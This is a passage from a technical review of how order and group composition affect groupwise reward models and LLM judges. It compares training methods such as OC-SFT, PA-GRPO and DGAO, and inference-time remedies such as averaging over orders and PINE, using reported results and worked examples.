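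A difference between inherited and fresh rankings counts against resampling only if the fresh rankings are more accurate. Developers can check this by, for example, asking an expert to judge the cases where the two disagree.

A subgroup can inherit the order of its candidates from the full group more easily than their scores. Yang and colleagues intend the scores in a group to be relative, with finer distinctions when the candidates are close in quality. Suppose an annotator gives three translations 10, 9 and 2. Without the worst one, the same annotator might give the other two 10 and 6, which keeps the order but widens the gap from one point to four. GRRM's training includes a reward for matching the gaps between scores, which is 1 for an exact match, 0.6 for an error of one point, 0.2 for two points and 0 for larger errors. If the subgroup inherited the original scores, a model that scored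 the pair 10 and 6 would get no reward for the gap. A developer who resamples such groups should therefore drop this reward or collect new scores.

### What two groupwise reward models did

GRRM's training data contain about 18,800 Chinese–English examples. For each source sentence, a translation model produced groups of two, three or four candidates in the ratio 1:1:3. On average, half the groups also included the human reference translation. Gemini-2.5-Pro then compared and ranked the candidates in each group. No labels came from rankings of larger groups, so the variation in group size is not subgroup resampling.

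The paper describes no shuffling step in its recipe. This matters little for the sampled translations, because they come from the same model with the same settings, so their order carries no information about quality. But the paper doesn't say where the human reference was placed in the group. If it was always in the same slot, that slot would often hold the best translation.

Shuffling is also harder for a model like GRRM, which writes a comparison before it gives its ranking. The comparison refers to "Translation A" and "Translation B", so the program has to change these labels whenever it reorders the group, and removing a translation leaves sentences about it in the comparison. These difficulties affect only the first stage of training, in which the model imitates written comparisons. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own comparison, and its reward depends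 on the final ranking and scores.

Yang and colleagues measured ranking accuracy as the share of within-group pairs whose order, including ties, matches the label. The last two columns separate the challenge set of idioms and slang from the five other external test sets, which have human ratings.

| Model | Held-out groups, Gemini's labels | Challenge set | Average of the five rated sets |
|---|---|---|---|
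| Random ranking | 43.5% | 44.7% | 39.1% |
| Pointwise, Bradley–Terry loss | 82.6% | 58.8% | 62.8% |
| GRRM, first stage only | 79.8% | 70.0% | 60.8% |
| GRRM, both stages | 83.2% | 73.9% | 62.5% |

GRRM did much better than the pointwise model on the challenge set and about as well elsewhere. The pointwise model was trained on pairs from the same Gemini rankings but, unlike GRRM, doesn't write out its reasoning, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from reading candidates together.

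The five rated sets also contain unusually large differences in quality. Randomly chosen translations often had similar human scores, so the researchers required every group to include its source sentence's best-rated and worst-rated translations. This makes the labels clearer but leaves open how well the model ranks the closely matched candidates that a single policy tends to produce. Yang and colleagues warn that accuracy may fall on groups much larger than those in training, and they used groups of four when training a policy with GRRM.

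Niu, He and colleagues (2026) took a simpler approach to group size in *From Absolute to Relative*. Their Ranking Reward Model always reads four answers and returns only a ranking. The mathematics version was trained on 25,000 examples. The labels rank every correct answer above every incorrect one. A pointwise reward model's scores normally determine the order among the correct answers and among the incorrect ones, but if those scores place an incorrect answer above a correct one, a stronger language model ranks the answers instead.

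This dataset would suit resampling unusually well. An answer's correctness and pointwise score don't depend on the other answers in the group, so for most groups, the ranking a subgroup inherits is exactly the one the labelling procedure would have produced. The exceptions are groups passed to the stronger model. If a group was passed on because of a single incorrect answer with too high a score, then without that answer the pointwise scores could have determined the ranking, perhaps putting the remaining answers in a different order. Niu and colleagues, however, describe neither resampling nor shuffling.

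Shuffling is especially important for their design because the model has a classification head that predicts a permutation of the inputs. The paper doesn't specify whether the head has one output for each possible ranking. If it does, four answers need 24 outputs, and the model has to learn each of them from examples. Shuffling a single annotated group into every order supplies an example for all 24. If the data always listed the answers from best to worst, only one output would ever be correct. Eight answers would need 40,320 outputs, so such a design would be hard to extend to larger groups.

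Larger groups have to be split before ranking. For eight answers, the program makes two sets of four, and the model ranks each answer within its own set. An answer's rank therefore depends on the split. Even if the model ranks perfectly, a random split puts the best and second-best answers in different sets with probability 4/7, and the second-best then ranks first in its set. Later steps reorder the answers by correctness and length, but the ranks from the two sets still determine the order among correct answers of similar length.

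The paper reports that the Ranking Reward Model's choices from several sampled answers were as good as or better than those of a pointwise model, and it gives results from policy training. It doesn't report the model's ranking accuracy, and neither of these results shows how stable the rankings are when candidates are reordered or grouped with different candidates.

### Adding a candidate instead of removing one

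In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) enlarged existing pairs of answers, whereas resampling can only make groups smaller. Their reward model, POLAR, scores a candidate by comparing it with a reference answer, so each training example needs three answers. Many of their prompts came from public datasets with only two. For these, they generated a third with a model chosen at random from GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, to reduce bias from the sources of the original answers.

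The old ranking doesn't include a new candidate, so it can't provide a label for it. Human annotators therefore ranked all three answers from scratch, for 150,000 prompts in total. The training loss then uses the best answer as the reference and trains the model to score the second-best above the worst.

The third answer comes from one of four models chosen at random, so it doesn't always carry the same model's style, but all four models are strong. If the third answer usually ranks first, it usually becomes the reference, and the comparison that trains the model is again between the two original answers. Dou and colleagues don't report how often this happened. They also describe the data inconsistently, writing in the main text that all three answers come from the same policy but giving the procedure above in the appendix. In their ablations, they remove the pre-training stage and the reference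 answers but don't test the choice of third answer.

The three recipes differ in ways that would affect both kinds of invariance:

| Model | Examples | Group size | Source of the ranking | Order of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRRM | about 18,800 | 2, 3 or 4 | Gemini-2.5-Pro, comparing the whole group | no shuffling described |
| Ranking Reward Model, mathematics | 25,000 | always 4 | correctness, then a pointwise model or a stronger language model | no shuffling described |
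| POLAR | 150,000 | always 3 | people, ranking all three answers | best answer serves as the reference |

### An experiment that would isolate resampling

None of the papers on DebiasFirst, GRRM, the Ranking Reward Model and POLAR reports an ablation that isolates subgroup resampling. The case for it in these models therefore rests on the theory and on the cues it removes. A direct test would start with groups of about eight candidates from one policy, annotated in random order, and train four versions of the same groupwise model:

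1. The first reads the full groups, shuffled.
2. The second reads one fixed subgroup from each group, shuffled. The sizes vary from group to group, but each candidate keeps the same companions throughout.
3. The third draws a new subgroup on every pass and inherits the ranking.
4. The fourth reads the same subgroups as the third, with a fresh annotation for each.

All four versions should process the same amount of text, because a model trained on full groups would otherwise get more training per step. Comparing the third version with the second would show what changing a candidate's companions adds, although the third would also train on more distinct candidates. A fifth version could control for that by splitting each group into fixed subgroups that together cover all eight candidates. Comparing the third with the fourth would show how much inheriting labels hurts.

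The test should cover new groups of several sizes, including some larger than any in training. For each group, researchers would keep two candidates fixed, replace one of the others, and count how often the fixed pair's relative ranking reverses. They would first average the scores over different candidate orders so that position bias doesn't affect the count. They should also measure accuracy against independent labels, since a model can rank candidates consistently but incorrectly.

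A smaller study could test, without any training, the assumption that candidates in a subgroup keep the order they had in the full group. Annotators would rank some full groups twice and also rank subgroups drawn from them. If pairs of candidates switched order more often between the full-group and subgroup rankings than between the two full-group rankings, the excess would count as an effect of removing the other candidates. The study would be inexpensive with a language model as the annotator, as in GRRM.

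## Training objectives that penalise inconsistent verdicts

A consistency objective scores several orders of the same group in one update and adds a penalty when the scores differ. Shuffling alone trains the reward model on different orders but never compares the scores. If candidate A scores 2.4 in one order and 1.6 in another a thousand steps later, the loss is computed separately for each, so the difference is not penalised.

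Training can penalise inconsistency in a model's scores or in its decisions. A penalty on scores is part of a supervised loss. It is differentiable, so training can adjust every weight in the network to reduce inconsistencies, even those too small to change the winner. Reinforcement learning can instead reward consistent decisions. This suits models that write out their reasoning before naming a winner, because training can't differentiate through sampled text and can only make highly rewarded texts more likely. However, a shift in the model's probabilities affects the reward only when it changes a sampled verdict.

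### A symmetry term for pairs

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, describe a pairwise reward model that they trained at ByteDance on 261,760 human comparisons. The model reads a prompt and two responses and gives a probability that one is better than the other. Every pair enters the training batch in both orders. If $p_1$ is the probability that A is better when A comes first, and $p_2$ the same probability when A comes second, the loss for the pair is

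$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\zeta\,(p_1-p_2)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss against the human label and $\zeta=0.1$. They kept the weight small on purpose, to leave some room for differences between positions.

At a weight of 0.1, the symmetry term penalises disagreement between the two orders less than the cross-entropy loss already does. Suppose annotators preferred A, and the model gives A probabilities of $p_1=0.8$ and $p_2=0.6$ in the two orders. The symmetry term adds 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004. The cross-entropy loss averages 0.367 over the two orders, but it would be 0.342 if the model gave the average log-odds in both. The disagreement therefore adds about 0.025 to the cross-entropy loss, six times as much as the symmetry term adds.

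The table shows the model's accuracy in each order and its accuracy after averaging its probabilities over both orders. The averaged verdict can be right only if the model is right in at least one order. So for each percentage point by which the averaged accuracy exceeds the mean of the two single-order accuracies, the model's verdict must flip on at least 2% of pairs. The fifth column gives this lower limit on the flip rate.

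| Test set | Front | Back | Both averaged | Flip rate, at least | Pointwise model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 68.3% | 68.4% | 69.5% | 2.3% | 65.8% |
| New kinds of prompt | 74.4% | 70.5% | 74.4% | 3.9% | 70.9% |
| RewardBench | 89.5% | 90.2% | 91.0% | 2.3% | about the same |

Some order dependence remained after training. Xu and colleagues don't report the actual flip rates, which could be much higher than these limits. They also didn't train a version without the symmetry term, so the term's contribution is unknown.

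### A penalty on the scores of a whole group

Frohmann and colleagues extended the idea from pairs to larger groups and tested it far more thoroughly. In their method, order-consistency supervised fine-tuning (OC-SFT), the prompt contains all the candidates and ends with a prefilled answer section with one slot per candidate. Each candidate's score is the average of the grades 0, 1, 2 and 3, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns to them in that candidate's slot. For example, a candidate with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% for the four grades scores 2.0. The model generates no text, so every score is differentiable.

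The training targets come from a teacher, by default the same model before training, which scores each group once. Let $t(a)$ be the teacher's score for candidate $a$, $s_i(a)$ the score of the model in training when it reads the group in the $i$-th of $N$ random orders, and $\hat s(a)$ the average of those $N$ scores. For a group of $n$ candidates, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_a\big(s_1(a)-t(a)\big)^2}_{\text{anchor}}+\lambda\underbrace{\frac1{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1n\sum_a\big(s_i(a)-\hat s(a)\big)^2}_{\text{consistency penalty}}.$$

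The penalty estimates the size of the order residual, the part of a score that changes with order alone. Frohmann and colleagues used two orders. If toast A scores 2.4 in the first and 1.6 in the second, and the teacher's score is 2.2, then A contributes 0.04 to the anchor and 0.16 to the penalty. Only the score from the first order is compared with the teacher's, so the second order affects training only through the penalty.

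Both terms are necessary. If $\lambda$ is zero, the second order has no effect and the method becomes ordinary training on the teacher's scores. Without the anchor, the model can bring the loss to zero by giving every candidate the same score. The paper reports this collapse but doesn't show a run that demonstrates it.

Scoring each group twice roughly doubles the computation in a training step. On five passage collections, increasing the number of orders from two to eight quadrupled the training computation but left ranking quality and stability about the same.

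### Similar rankings, different decisions

Frohmann and colleagues compared OC-SFT with four other ways of training Qwen3-4B, an open language model, on three tasks: ranking passages for a search query, finding the passages that support an answer, and ranking responses to a prompt. The first baseline used the teacher's scores from a single order, and the second used their average over ten orders. The third, permutation augmentation, used the same two shuffled orders as OC-SFT and trained the model towards the teacher's scores on each, but didn't penalise disagreement between them. The fourth adapted DebiasFirst, the passage ranker trained with weighted losses.

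They measured what happens downstream when the candidates are reshuffled:

- For passages, a fixed threshold decides which ones to keep. The overlap is the number kept in both of two orders divided by the number kept in either.
- For question answering, another model reads the five highest-scoring passages. The answer flip rate is how often its answer differs between two orders.
- For responses, the best and worst become a preference pair for training another model. The pair flip rate is how often that pair differs.

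Quality in the table is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated over the top ten results for passages and the top one for responses.

| Training method | Passage quality | Overlap of kept passages | Answer flip rate | Response quality | Pair flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.370 | 0.439 | 0.221 | 0.655 | 0.877 |
| Single-order teacher | 0.449 | 0.656 | 0.177 | 0.684 | 0.869 |
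| Ten-order teacher | 0.455 | 0.743 | 0.149 | 0.693 | 0.724 |
| DebiasFirst | 0.454 | 0.759 | 0.164 | 0.694 | 0.718 |
| Permutation augmentation | 0.455 | 0.760 | 0.162 | 0.696 | 0.707 |
| OC-SFT | 0.459 | 0.835 | 0.125 | 0.701 | 0.661 |

The five trained scorers are within 0.010 of one another in passage quality, but the overlap of the passages they keep ranges from 0.66 to 0.84. Two sets of ten passages have an overlap of 0.67 if they share eight passages and 0.82 if they share nine. Comparing the scorers only on ranking quality would miss this difference, because swapping two similar passages barely affects the ranking measure, while a small change in score near the threshold can add or remove a passage.

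The comparison with permutation augmentation comes closest to isolating the penalty's effect. With the single-order teacher, 20.9% of passage pairs ranked differently under two random orders, compared with 12.9% with permutation augmentation and 8.3% with OC-SFT. Training on shuffled copies therefore accounted for nearly two thirds of the improvement, and the penalty for the rest. OC-SFT had the advantage of a tuned penalty weight, but the researchers chose that weight for ranking quality on held-out data, not for stability.

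OC-SFT's passage rankings were more stable than the ten-order teacher's on all 12 base models. With only 1,000 labelled queries, OC-SFT was more stable than the ten-order method with 30,000 on all but one collection.

### The results for responses

The most instability remained in response ranking, the task closest to reward modelling, where OC-SFT's preference pair still differed between two orders 66% of the time.

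Part of that comes from how the model processes larger groups. It takes four responses per prompt, and only one of the five test collections, RewardBench-2, has groups that small. In the other four, reshuffling also moves responses between prompts, so different responses appear together. On RewardBench-2, where only the order changes, the pair flip rate fell from 75.7% with the single-order teacher to 44.7% with permutation augmentation and 35.6% with OC-SFT. Choosing the best and worst of four at random would give 91.7%.

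Frohmann and colleagues also measured the share of prompts for which the top choice was right in some of ten orders and wrong in others. For untrained Qwen3-4B, this share averaged 65.4% over the four collections that label responses as simply right or wrong. OC-SFT reduced the average to 45.3%, and reduced the share on RewardBench-2 from 66.1% to 29.5%. Accuracy from a single order rose from 68.0% to 71.9%, while averaging the untrained model's scores over ten orders gave 73.7%.

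A stable scorer can still be less accurate than a good pointwise one. On RewardBench-2, Skywork-Reward-V2, a pointwise model similar in size to OC-SFT, had a response quality of 0.82, compared with 0.69 for OC-SFT. Skywork also led on two other collections, while OC-SFT led on the two that test mathematics and knowledge. Skywork was trained on far more preference data, so the gap doesn't show that pointwise scoring is better.

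Order can also affect a decision after scoring is finished, and a penalty on scores can't remove that effect. When the researchers prompted GPT-5.4 for whole-number grades, it gave both candidates the same grade in nearly half of all pairs. Its pair flip rate was 48.9% when they broke ties by a rule that ignores order, but 85.1% when tied responses stayed in their input order.

### When the companions change

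During training, OC-SFT compares different orders of the same candidates but never replaces a candidate. To test whether its benefit extends to replacements, Frohmann and colleagues took the top 100 passages for each query, removed one at random and appended the next passage from the search results. They then compared the rankings of the 99 shared passages before and after the replacement.

| Training method | Passage pairs that changed order | Queries whose top ten changed |
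|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 74.6% |
| Single-order teacher | 9.9% | 65.0% |
| Ten-order teacher | 6.3% | 51.5% |
| OC-SFT | 3.1% | 36.3% |

The improvement is large, but the test measures sensitivity to order as well as to group composition. Removing a passage moves every later passage up one place. Because the model reads 20 passages at a time, the first passage of each later block also moves into the block before it. A scorer whose scores vary less with order would therefore do better on this test, even if its average scores across orders depended on the other passages in the group as much as before.

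Another measurement suggests this may be part of the explanation. The width effect is the difference between a passage's score averaged over orderings of a group of 20 and its score when read alone. Its typical size was 0.245 standard deviations with permutation augmentation and 0.232 with OC-SFT, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The penalty applies only to the residual, so it does not directly penalise the width effect.

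Developers could in principle score the same two toasts in several subgroups and penalise changes in the gap between their scores. There is some indirect support for this from OC-SFT, which didn't make scores stable when the researchers renamed the labels attached to the passages. A version of the penalty that compared renamed labels did help, in all six combinations of model and collection they tried. One drawback is that a penalty on companion effects strong enough to hold every score fixed would in effect make the model pointwise.

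### Rewards for consistent decisions

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, apply the idea to judges that write out their reasoning. Their method, PA-GRPO, shows the judge each pair in both orders and samples eight verdicts per order. A verdict scores +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. It also gains $\lambda$ if its winner matches that of the same-numbered verdict in the other order, and loses $\lambda$ otherwise. Small further rewards encourage a suitable length and format.

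PA-GRPO also changes the baseline. Ordinary GRPO compares each verdict only with others from the same prompt, and the two orders count as different prompts. PA-GRPO pools the verdicts from both orders before it computes the advantages. Suppose A is the better toast, but the judge always picks whichever comes first. With two verdicts per order and $\lambda=1$:

| | A first, verdict 1 | A first, verdict 2 | B first, verdict 1 | B first, verdict 2 |
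|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner named | A | A | B | B |
| Reward for accuracy | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Advantage in ordinary GRPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for consistency | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total reward | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Advantage in PA-GRPO | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from this pair, because all the verdicts within each order earn the same reward. Pooling the verdicts from both orders provides a signal, because the wrong verdicts then earn less than the group average. The consistency reward adds nothing here, since it lowers every total equally.

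The pairing matters when verdicts vary within an order. If the last verdict were A instead of B, the totals would be 0, 2, −2 and 2, and the advantages would be −0.30, +0.90, −1.51 and +0.90. The first verdict is right but gets a negative advantage because its partner is wrong. The judge samples its verdicts independently, so the pairing is arbitrary. This adds noise to single updates but should average out over many.

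The weight $\lambda$ needs more care. Suppose the judge is right with probability $p$ in the other order. A right verdict then earns $1+\lambda(2p-1)$ on average and a wrong one earns the negative of that, so being right is worth

$$2\big[1+\lambda(2p-1)\big].$$

With $\lambda=1$, the value used for the main results, a right verdict earns on average $4p$ more reward than a wrong one, where $p$ is the probability that the judge is right in the other order. This difference is never negative. With $\lambda=2$, it is $8p-2$, so a wrong verdict earns more when $p$ is below 0.25. Zheng and colleagues tried both values on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy was 0.3 to 1.2 points lower with $\lambda=2$ on all four judging benchmarks, which fits the calculation but is too small a difference to confirm it.

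A simpler reward avoids the problem. Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) trained a judge, J1, with a reward for being right in both orders. If that reward is 1 and every other outcome gives 0, a right verdict receives $p$ on average and a wrong one receives 0. This incentive has the same form as PA-GRPO's with $\lambda=1$, but without a weight that could be set wrongly.

### What PA-GRPO changed

Zheng and colleagues took the training pairs from Chatbot Arena and kept only those on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had changed its verdict when the order was swapped. The table gives accuracy and consistency, the percentage of pairs with the same winner in both orders. The ordinary GRPO baseline also trained on both orders but treated them as separate prompts.

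| Model | RewardBench, untrained | RewardBench, GRPO | RewardBench, PA-GRPO | JudgeBench, untrained | JudgeBench, GRPO | JudgeBench, PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.5 / 31.5 | 70.9 / 76.9 | 71.0 / 82.7 | 35.0 / 34.8 | 48.2 / 56.1 | 57.1 / 58.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.3 / 73.8 | 86.8 / 86.7 | 84.4 / 88.9 | 43.9 / 45.5 | 50.4 / 62.6 | 60.1 / 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.4 / 84.3 | 88.2 / 91.4 | 90.5 / 92.1 | 55.4 / 62.1 | 61.4 / 74.2 | 59.4 / 75.2 |

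Most of the gain in consistency again comes from ordinary GRPO, much as most of OC-SFT's gain came from permutation augmentation. Across three models and four judging benchmarks, PA-GRPO was more consistent than ordinary GRPO in all 12 comparisons and more accurate in 10. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points for Qwen3-8B on RewardBench and by 2.0 points for Qwen3-32B on JudgeBench.

The two parts of the method seem to depend on each other, though the reason is unclear. On JudgeBench, adding only the consistency reward to GRPO lowered Llama's accuracy by 0.2 points, adding only the pooled baseline raised it by 1.1, and adding both raised it by 8.9. The paper averages three training runs but doesn't report how much they varied.

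The judge's learned stability was also partly specific to the change used in training, which swapped the two answers but left the labels "A" and "B" in position. On another benchmark, PreferenceBench, Llama's consistency after PA-GRPO was 87.2% for that change, 66.9% when each answer kept its label and only the display order changed, and 62.8% when only the labels changed. An audit that repeats the training swap can therefore overstate the judge's robustness.

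For multiple-choice questions with four options, PA-GRPO uses five of the 24 possible orders. Four are rotations, and the fifth is a reversal that changes which option follows which. It rewards an answer for matching the most common answer across these orders. On TinyMMLU, a small test of general knowledge, using all 24 orders raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 75% to 77% but took nearly five times the computation.

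### Rewarding accuracy across orders

A third reinforcement-learning design gives no reward for agreement as such. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Order Fairness*, call it dual group advantage optimization (DGAO) and apply it to models that answer questions from a set of documents or examples. For each question, the model produces one answer in each of several orders. An answer earns a reward $R$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $g$ be the average reward for one question over its orders, and $b$ the average over all questions in the batch. The two advantages are $g-b$, which compares the question with the rest of the batch, and $R-g$, which compares the answer with the same question's other answers. DGAO weights them with a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

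$$A=\alpha\,(g-b)+(1-\alpha)(R-g)=(1-\alpha)R+(2\alpha-1)g-\alpha b.$$

In the rearranged form on the right, the term in $g$ disappears at $\alpha=1/2$, and each answer is compared with the batch average. An answer gains from the model's success on the same question in other orders only when $\alpha$ is above 1/2.

Suppose a batch has two questions in four orders each. The model is right every time on the first question and once on the second, so $b=0.625$. With $\alpha=0.5$, every right answer has an advantage of about 0.19, whichever question it belongs to. With $\alpha=0.8$, right answers to the first question have 0.30, but the single right answer to the second has −0.15, because the model failed in the other three orders. Wrong answers to the second question still do worse, at −0.35. (DGAO then rescales all the advantages in the batch.)

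Chu and colleagues report that DGAO improved accuracy and stability on document questions, mathematics and classification, but they did not test it on reward models.

### Consistency without attention to content

A model can satisfy a consistency requirement while getting worse at its task. The simplest way is to give every candidate the same score, such as 1.5, regardless of its content, so the verdict never changes.

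Chu and colleagues describe a possible case in ordinary fine-tuning. They trained two small models on eight shuffled copies of every example and compared them with models trained on one copy of each. They measured consistency as the share of the eight orders that gave the most common answer.

| Model and task | Accuracy, one copy | Accuracy, eight copies | Consistency, one copy | Consistency, eight copies |
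|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, document questions | 58.8% | 56.3% | 81.2% | 86.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B, document questions | 59.7% | 58.7% | 78.1% | 83.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 22.8% | 14.4% | 56.9% | 59.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, mathematics | 15.2% | 12.2% | 44.4% | 48.3% |

They conclude that pursuing consistency can lead a model to repeat wrong answers. That matches the outcome, but the training had no term that rewarded consistency, and all eight copies had the correct answer as their target. Overfitting from the repetition could also explain the loss of accuracy. Frohmann and colleagues found that training on two shuffled orders slightly improved quality.

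Each objective relies on its labels to keep the model from ignoring content. In the ByteDance model, a probability of 50% in both orders satisfies the symmetry term but leaves a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. In OC-SFT, equal scores for all candidates would be far from the teacher's scores. The model could still fail in a milder way by squeezing all its scores closer together, which would also shrink the differences between orders. Frohmann and colleagues checked for this by dividing the typical residual by the spread of the scores. The ratio was 0.33 with the single-order teacher and 0.15 with OC-SFT, so the scores became more stable relative to their spread. Exact ties increased but remained rare, at 0.35% of pairs.

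PA-GRPO offers weaker protection against consistent errors. If every verdict on a pair is wrong, they all receive −1 for accuracy and +1 for consistency. The rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. In multiple-choice questions with $\lambda=1$, a right answer receives no more reward than a wrong one whenever the wrong one is the most common choice, because the gain in accuracy and loss in consistency cancel out. DGAO handles consistent errors better, since a question that the model always gets wrong has an advantage below the batch average, and training makes those wrong answers less likely.

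None of these safeguards can correct the labels themselves, for example if annotators or a teacher favour long toasts.

### How the objectives compare

| Method | Compared in one update | Cost | Change in accuracy | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance symmetry term | one pair in both orders | two passes per pair | unknown, since no version lacks the term | a pairwise reward model |
| OC-SFT | one group in two orders | about twice that of single-order training | slightly higher than all four trained baselines | passages, supporting documents and responses |
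| PA-GRPO | a pair in two orders, or a question in five | 16 or 40 sampled outputs | higher than GRPO in 10 of 12 judging tests | pairwise judges and multiple choice |
| DGAO | one question in several orders | one sampled output per order | reported as higher | document questions, mathematics and classification |

All four methods rearrange a fixed set of candidates. Their accuracy figures come from different tasks and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Frohmann and colleagues left PA-GRPO out of their comparison because its reward depends on a decision, and adapting it to continuous scores would have made it a different method. Their response-ranking experiment remains the closest test of a consistency penalty on a groupwise reward model, although its training targets came from an untrained language model rather than from ranked candidates.

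## Averaging over orders, and designs that cannot see order

Consistency training reduces order dependence but doesn't remove it. Developers can also average each candidate's scores over several orders at scoring time, or change the network so that order can't affect the scores.

### Averaging over several orders

To average over orders, a program shuffles the group K times, scores every version, matches the scores to the candidates and takes each candidate's mean. If the K orders are random and independent, then

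$$\hat s_K(a\mid C)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}s(a\mid C,\pi_k),\qquad \operatorname{Var}\big[\hat s_K(a\mid C)\big]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_\pi\big[\delta(a\mid C,\pi)\big]}{K}.$$

The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many calls. Suppose toast A's lead over toast B is roughly normally distributed across orders, with a mean of 0.2 points and a standard deviation of 0.4.

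| Orders averaged | Standard deviation of the lead | Chance that B ranks above A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 24% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 16% |
| 8 | 0.14 | 8% |
| 16 | 0.10 | 2% |

A pair has only two orders, so two calls remove the whole error. Four candidates would need 24.

With only a few calls, carefully chosen orders balance position effects better than random ones. If the model adds one point to whichever toast comes first, a toast's average bonus over four random orders has an expected value of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.22. Over the four rotations ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, the average is exactly 0.25 for every toast, so the bonus doesn't change the ranking. But A comes before B in three of the four rotations, which matters when later candidates are scored with more context. Adding the reverse of each rotation corrects this imbalance and brings the total to eight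 calls.

A method that takes less compute is to sort the candidates by a fixed key, such as alphabetical order, before every call. Every shuffled version then produces the same input, so the flip rate drops to zero. The model's position bias remains, but an order audit can no longer detect it. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, warn that sorting can also preserve a correlation between the key and the right answer.

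Averaging over orders can't raise a convex loss when the labels don't depend on order, but it doesn't remove composition effects. Averaging over only a few orders can also leave much of the order dependence. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, tried averaging on a Llama 3.2 3B model that ranked films for users without fine-tuning. Kendall's τ between rankings from different input orders rose from 0.54 to 0.69, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

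### Shuffled grids of images

Zhang and colleagues average scores over K shuffled grids in the groupwise reward for Qwen-Image-PE. Each grid contains all the images, and the judge scores them together, one criterion at a time. K is much smaller than the number of images, so the method needs fewer calls than pointwise or pairwise scoring. But the judge processes every image K times per criterion, compared with once in pointwise scoring.

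In blinded comparisons of image pairs, people preferred the image with the higher groupwise score 59.1% of the time and the image with the higher pointwise score 50.9% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

Both methods used the same rubric, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shuffling. The groupwise scores benefit from the other images in view as well as from averaging over several calls. Separating the two effects would require a groupwise score from a single grid and a pointwise score averaged over K repeated calls. The treatment of ties could also matter. If a tie counts as a disagreement, a judge that gives many images the same score gets a lower agreement rate even if it never scores the wrong image higher.

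### Shuffling within groups of database queries

*Replacing Training with Memory* (Jeong, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of averaging for a prompted model that selects database queries. A language model first translates a question into several candidate queries in SQL, a database language. The system runs them all, and the selector reads the queries with their results and picks one.

The simplest version shuffles all the candidates repeatedly, ranks them in each order and averages the ranks. Jeong and colleagues instead put queries that return the same result next to each other, with the largest group first, and shuffle only within these groups. If eight queries form two groups of four, this leaves 576 of the 40,320 possible orders.

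When the top two candidates are close, a pointwise reward model can decide between them. The program takes the difference in rank between the two in each order and calculates

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt K},$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean difference and $s_d$ its standard deviation. It declares a tie if Student's t-distribution gives less than 95% confidence in the leader. With differences of 2, 1, −1 and 2 over four orders, $t$ is 1.41 and the confidence 87%, so the pointwise model decides. Differences of 2, 1, 1 and 2 give over 99%, and the leader wins.

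To measure consistency, they gave the selector the same eight queries in two different orders and counted how often it made the same choice.

| Method | Same choice | Same choice, and correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.58% | 8.67% |
| One order | 18.98% | 11.46% |
| Averaging, all candidates shuffled | 23.04% | 14.18% |
| Averaging, shuffled within groups | 29.04% | 19.18% |
| Averaging within groups, with tie-break | 33.17% | 22.63% |

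The gain from 23.04% to 29.04% probably comes from sorting the groups by size rather than from better averaging. Sorting removes much of the input order before the candidates reach the selector. It also puts the most common result first, so any preference for early candidates favors that result, which in SQL is often right. A reward model for mathematics could group solutions by final answer in the same way, but retirement toasts have no comparable result to group by.

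The low consistency also matters less because eight queries produced only about two distinct results on average. Many changed choices must therefore have replaced one query with another that returns the same result, which may explain why accuracy hardly changed. On one set of candidates, the selector's accuracy was 72.23% with a single order and 72.62% with the full method. Averaging without the tie-break also gave 72.23%, so the whole gain in that setting came from the pointwise model's tie-break.

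### PINE: every candidate reads every other

Averaging treats the model as a black box. Wang and colleagues instead changed the two operations through which order reaches the scores, causal attention and position encodings. Their method, PINE, works on an existing language model without further training. For toasts A, B, C and D, it does the following at every layer:

1. It lets the tokens of each toast draw on all the other toasts, including those that stand later in the input. Inside a toast, tokens still draw only on earlier tokens, so its sentences keep their word order.
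2. For each toast in turn, it measures how strongly that toast's tokens attend to each of the others, with position encodings switched off. It divides the total by the other toast's length, because a plain sum would favour long candidates.
3. It assigns new positions according to these measurements. The toast doing the reading counts as last, and the toast it attends to most comes just before it. If A attends most to B, then to D, then to C, A's tokens treat the order as C, D, B, A. B's tokens may use a different order.
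4. It does the same for the text after the toasts, where the model writes its verdict.

The proof of invariance goes layer by layer. A word's initial representation doesn't depend on where its toast appears in the order. None of the four steps uses the original order, and the transformer's remaining operations treat each token separately, so the first layer's output doesn't depend on the order either. The same argument applies to each later layer.

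The guarantee covers the order of whole blocks of text. A label such as "Toast A" inside a block counts as content, so renaming the toasts can still change the verdict. Composition invariance doesn't follow either, because each toast's representation now depends on every other toast in the group.

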